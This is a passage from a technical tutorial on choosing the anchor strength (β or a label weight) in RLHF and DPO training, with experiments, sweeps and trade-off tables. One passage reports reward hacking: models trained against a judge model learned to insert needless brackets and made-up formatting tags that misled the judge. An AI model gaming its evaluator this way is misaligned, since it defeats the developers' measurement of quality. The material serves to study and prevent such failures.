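The token-by-token version is not exact, because it ignores how the choice of one token affects what can follow. Suppose a response can open with A or B, and both models choose each opening half the time. A always has the same continuation. B has two, which the reference model writes equally often and the trained model writes 90% and 10% of the time. At m = 2, the exact formula gives B a probability of 62%, because training made one of its continuations much more likely. Token-by-token mixing leaves B at 50%. At m = 0.5, the exact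 figure is 47%, so the error is much smaller, and mixing between the two models is safer than going beyond the trained one.

Large values of m are suspect for two other reasons. The formula assumes that training reached the optimum, which real runs may not do. And if the policy never found an exploit at the original β, mixing the two models won't reveal it, even though retraining with a weaker anchor might.

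Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a model trained at β = 0.1. They tried values of m equivalent to anchor strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, retrained the model at each strength for comparison, and had a more capable model judge the summaries. The mixed and retrained models generally performed alike, and results from both showed that β = 0.1 was too strong for this task. They also measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. On this measure, the gap between the mixed and retrained models grew as m rose above 1.

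In another test, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. When m was close to zero, the model invented points. At m = 2, an example response was faithful and readable, but at m = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

Their results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, show how much we can learn from one extra candidate. Zephyr's developers had trained it at β = 0.1 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Mixing suggested that a stronger anchor would hardly lower its score on MT-Bench, a set of questions on which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. The researchers then retrained it at β = 0.2. The last three columns are percentages, and the average covers six tests.

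| Model | MT-Bench | School mathematics | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 36.5 | 43.6 | 59.8 |
| β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |

Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 recovered nearly three-quarters of the lost mathematical ability. The MT-Bench score fell by 0.14 points, so a developer who watched only that benchmark would have kept β at 0.1. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by under 3 points.

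Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so the method is better suited to searching for a strength than to everyday use. A developer can use it to find promising strengths and retrain only at those. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same identity during DPO training to choose a separate β for each example. The two-model method doesn't carry over directly to a label anchor, because the best policy under that anchor does not have the exponential form.

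### A procedure for choosing

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so the reward should first be put on a standard scale. To do this, you can sample several outputs per prompt from the reference model, find the typical standard deviation of the reward among outputs for the same prompt, and divide every reward by that number. The number should stay fixed throughout all runs, since rescaling during training would change the strength of the anchor.

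This scale gives a rough idea of which values of β to try. If the rewards for a prompt followed a normal distribution, the best policy would raise the average reward by 1/β standard deviations, at a KL of 1/(2β²). That is one standard deviation and a KL of 0.5 at β = 1, and 3.3 standard deviations and a KL of 5.6 at β = 0.3. At β = 0.1 it would be 10 standard deviations and a KL of 50, far beyond anything the reference model normally writes. A label weight is easier to interpret, because in the single-input formula the anchor can lower the reward by at most λ.

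The next step is to try strengths on a logarithmic scale, such as 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The best policy depends on r/β, which roughly triples with each of these steps. With equal steps, such as 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, most of the runs would produce nearly identical policies. In the three-output example, moving from β = 0.5 to 0.3 changed quality by only 0.012, while moving from 0.2 to 0.1 cut it by 0.258. The comparison should also include the starting model and a run with no anchor. All the runs should be as long as the final one, because a weak anchor can look safe in a short run. Repeating the most promising settings with new random seeds shows how much of the difference between them is chance.

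The next step is to score every trained model on the reserve metrics and discard any setting that another one dominates. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on the reward and every reserve metric, and better on at least one of them. Differences within the margin of error should count as ties.

Suppose a developer of the news summariser is choosing among four anchor strengths. With the weakest anchor, the model gains 12 points of reward and loses 6 points on a reserve metric for factual accuracy. With a medium anchor it gains 9 and loses 1, and with a strong one it gains 4 and loses nothing. With the fourth setting it gains 8 and loses 2, so the developer can drop that setting because the medium anchor is better on both measures.

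Choosing among the other three settings requires a judgement about how much accuracy matters. Let w be the number of reward points that would make up for one lost point of accuracy. The value of each setting is then its reward gain minus w times its accuracy loss.

| Anchor | Value | w = 0.2 | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12 − 6w | **10.8** | 6 | −6 | −24 |
| Medium | 9 − w | 8.8 | **8** | **6** | 3 |
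| Strong | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

The weak and medium anchors tie when 12 − 6w = 9 − w, at w = 0.6. The medium and strong anchors tie when 9 − w = 4, at w = 5. The medium anchor is best for any w between 0.6 and 5, so the developer doesn't need a precise value of w. Two colleagues who put it at 1 and 4 would both choose the medium anchor.

The same arithmetic can help decide which measurements deserve more effort. If the medium anchor's true loss were 3 points instead of 1, it would be the best choice only for w between 1 and 1.67, so a larger test of that model could be more useful than another training run. The gains need checking too, because a point of proxy reward may not correspond to a full point of quality. If people noticed only half of each gain, the values would be 6 − 6w, 4.5 − w and 2, and the medium anchor would be best for w between 0.3 and 2.5. A less trustworthy reward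 therefore shifts the choice towards a stronger anchor.

A weighted sum is the wrong tool when some losses are unacceptable whatever the gains elsewhere. If the publisher won't tolerate a fall of more than 2 points in accuracy, that limit rules out the weak anchor whatever the value of w. If there are several reserve metrics, each needs its own weight or limit, because averaging them first could hide a collapse in one behind small gains in the others.

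### Allowing for what nobody measured

Reserve metrics cover only the qualities that someone thought to test. If w is 0.5, the weak anchor scores 9 in the invented comparison and the medium anchor scores 8.5. But if the accuracy metric measures only half of the real harm, the true losses for the weak, medium and strong anchors are 12, 2 and 0, and their values become 6, 8 and 4. With the same measurements, the medium anchor is now clearly better.

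The true multiple is unknown, but there are reasons to expect some hidden loss, not just hidden change in either direction. If the starting model already writes well, undirected changes are more likely to make its writing worse than better. Reward training also pushes the model toward outputs that the reward overrates. And a developer who picks the setting with the best measured results may pick one that does damage outside the measurements. With the length penalty, for example, accuracy fell on open questions but not on multiple-choice questions.

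Anchoring too strongly is also a less serious mistake than anchoring too weakly. On Gao and colleagues' fitted curves, stopping well short of the peak loses less than going far past it. A developer who anchors too strongly can see the shortfall in reward and train again with a weaker anchor, whereas too weak an anchor may do harm that the developer discovers only after release.

This argument holds only if the anchor preserves something good, which anchoring to labels that are unfaithful summaries would not do. The argument is also weaker for tasks where only a checkable final answer matters, because a strong anchor may reduce accuracy there with little benefit. For the summariser, it is reasonable to choose a somewhat stronger anchor than the measured results alone would suggest.

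### When a better reward is the better remedy

Sometimes every strength gives a poor result. An anchor can only set the balance between the starting model's behaviour and what the reward encourages. If the reward encourages the wrong thing from the first step, a stronger anchor only slows the decline. The best an anchor could have done for the legal model was to leave it unchanged. Reserve losses that appear in a sweep as soon as the reward rises suggest this problem. The type of anchor may also be at fault. In the mathematics runs, no β gave lasting improvement, but ARMOR's reference answers did.

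Ackermann and colleagues directly compared a better reward with a stronger anchor. They trained Qwen models on school mathematics problems, using two rewards for correctness. One was a rule that checked the final answer against the known one, and the other was a score from a small judge model that also saw the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved. Its last row shows the gradient penalty described earlier, with no KL penalty.

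| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No anchor | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the judge and no anchor, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9%. Models trained with the judge learned to add needless brackets and made-up formatting tags that misled it. The KL penalty raised the larger model's accuracy to 55.5%, but replacing the judge with the rule raised it to 72.9% without any anchor. With the rule, adding the KL penalty barely changed the larger model's accuracy and lowered the smaller model's by 8 points. The researchers used the same β with both rewards and did not tune it, so a different value might have narrowed these gaps.

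When a developer can name a flaw and check the correction, improving the reward is the first thing to try. If the summariser leaves sentences unfinished, the developer can penalise unfinished sentences. If a judge gives credit for half-met criteria, splitting each criterion in two may fix the problem. Tightening the anchor instead would suppress useful changes along with the flaw. The anchor is more useful against flaws that nobody has found yet, and for qualities that are hard to score, such as tone.

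Correcting the reward can push the policy towards a different fault. A developer who adds the factual-accuracy metric to the summariser's reward also needs a new reserve metric to replace it. The new reward will have a different scale and different weaknesses, so the developer has to repeat the sweep over β or λ.
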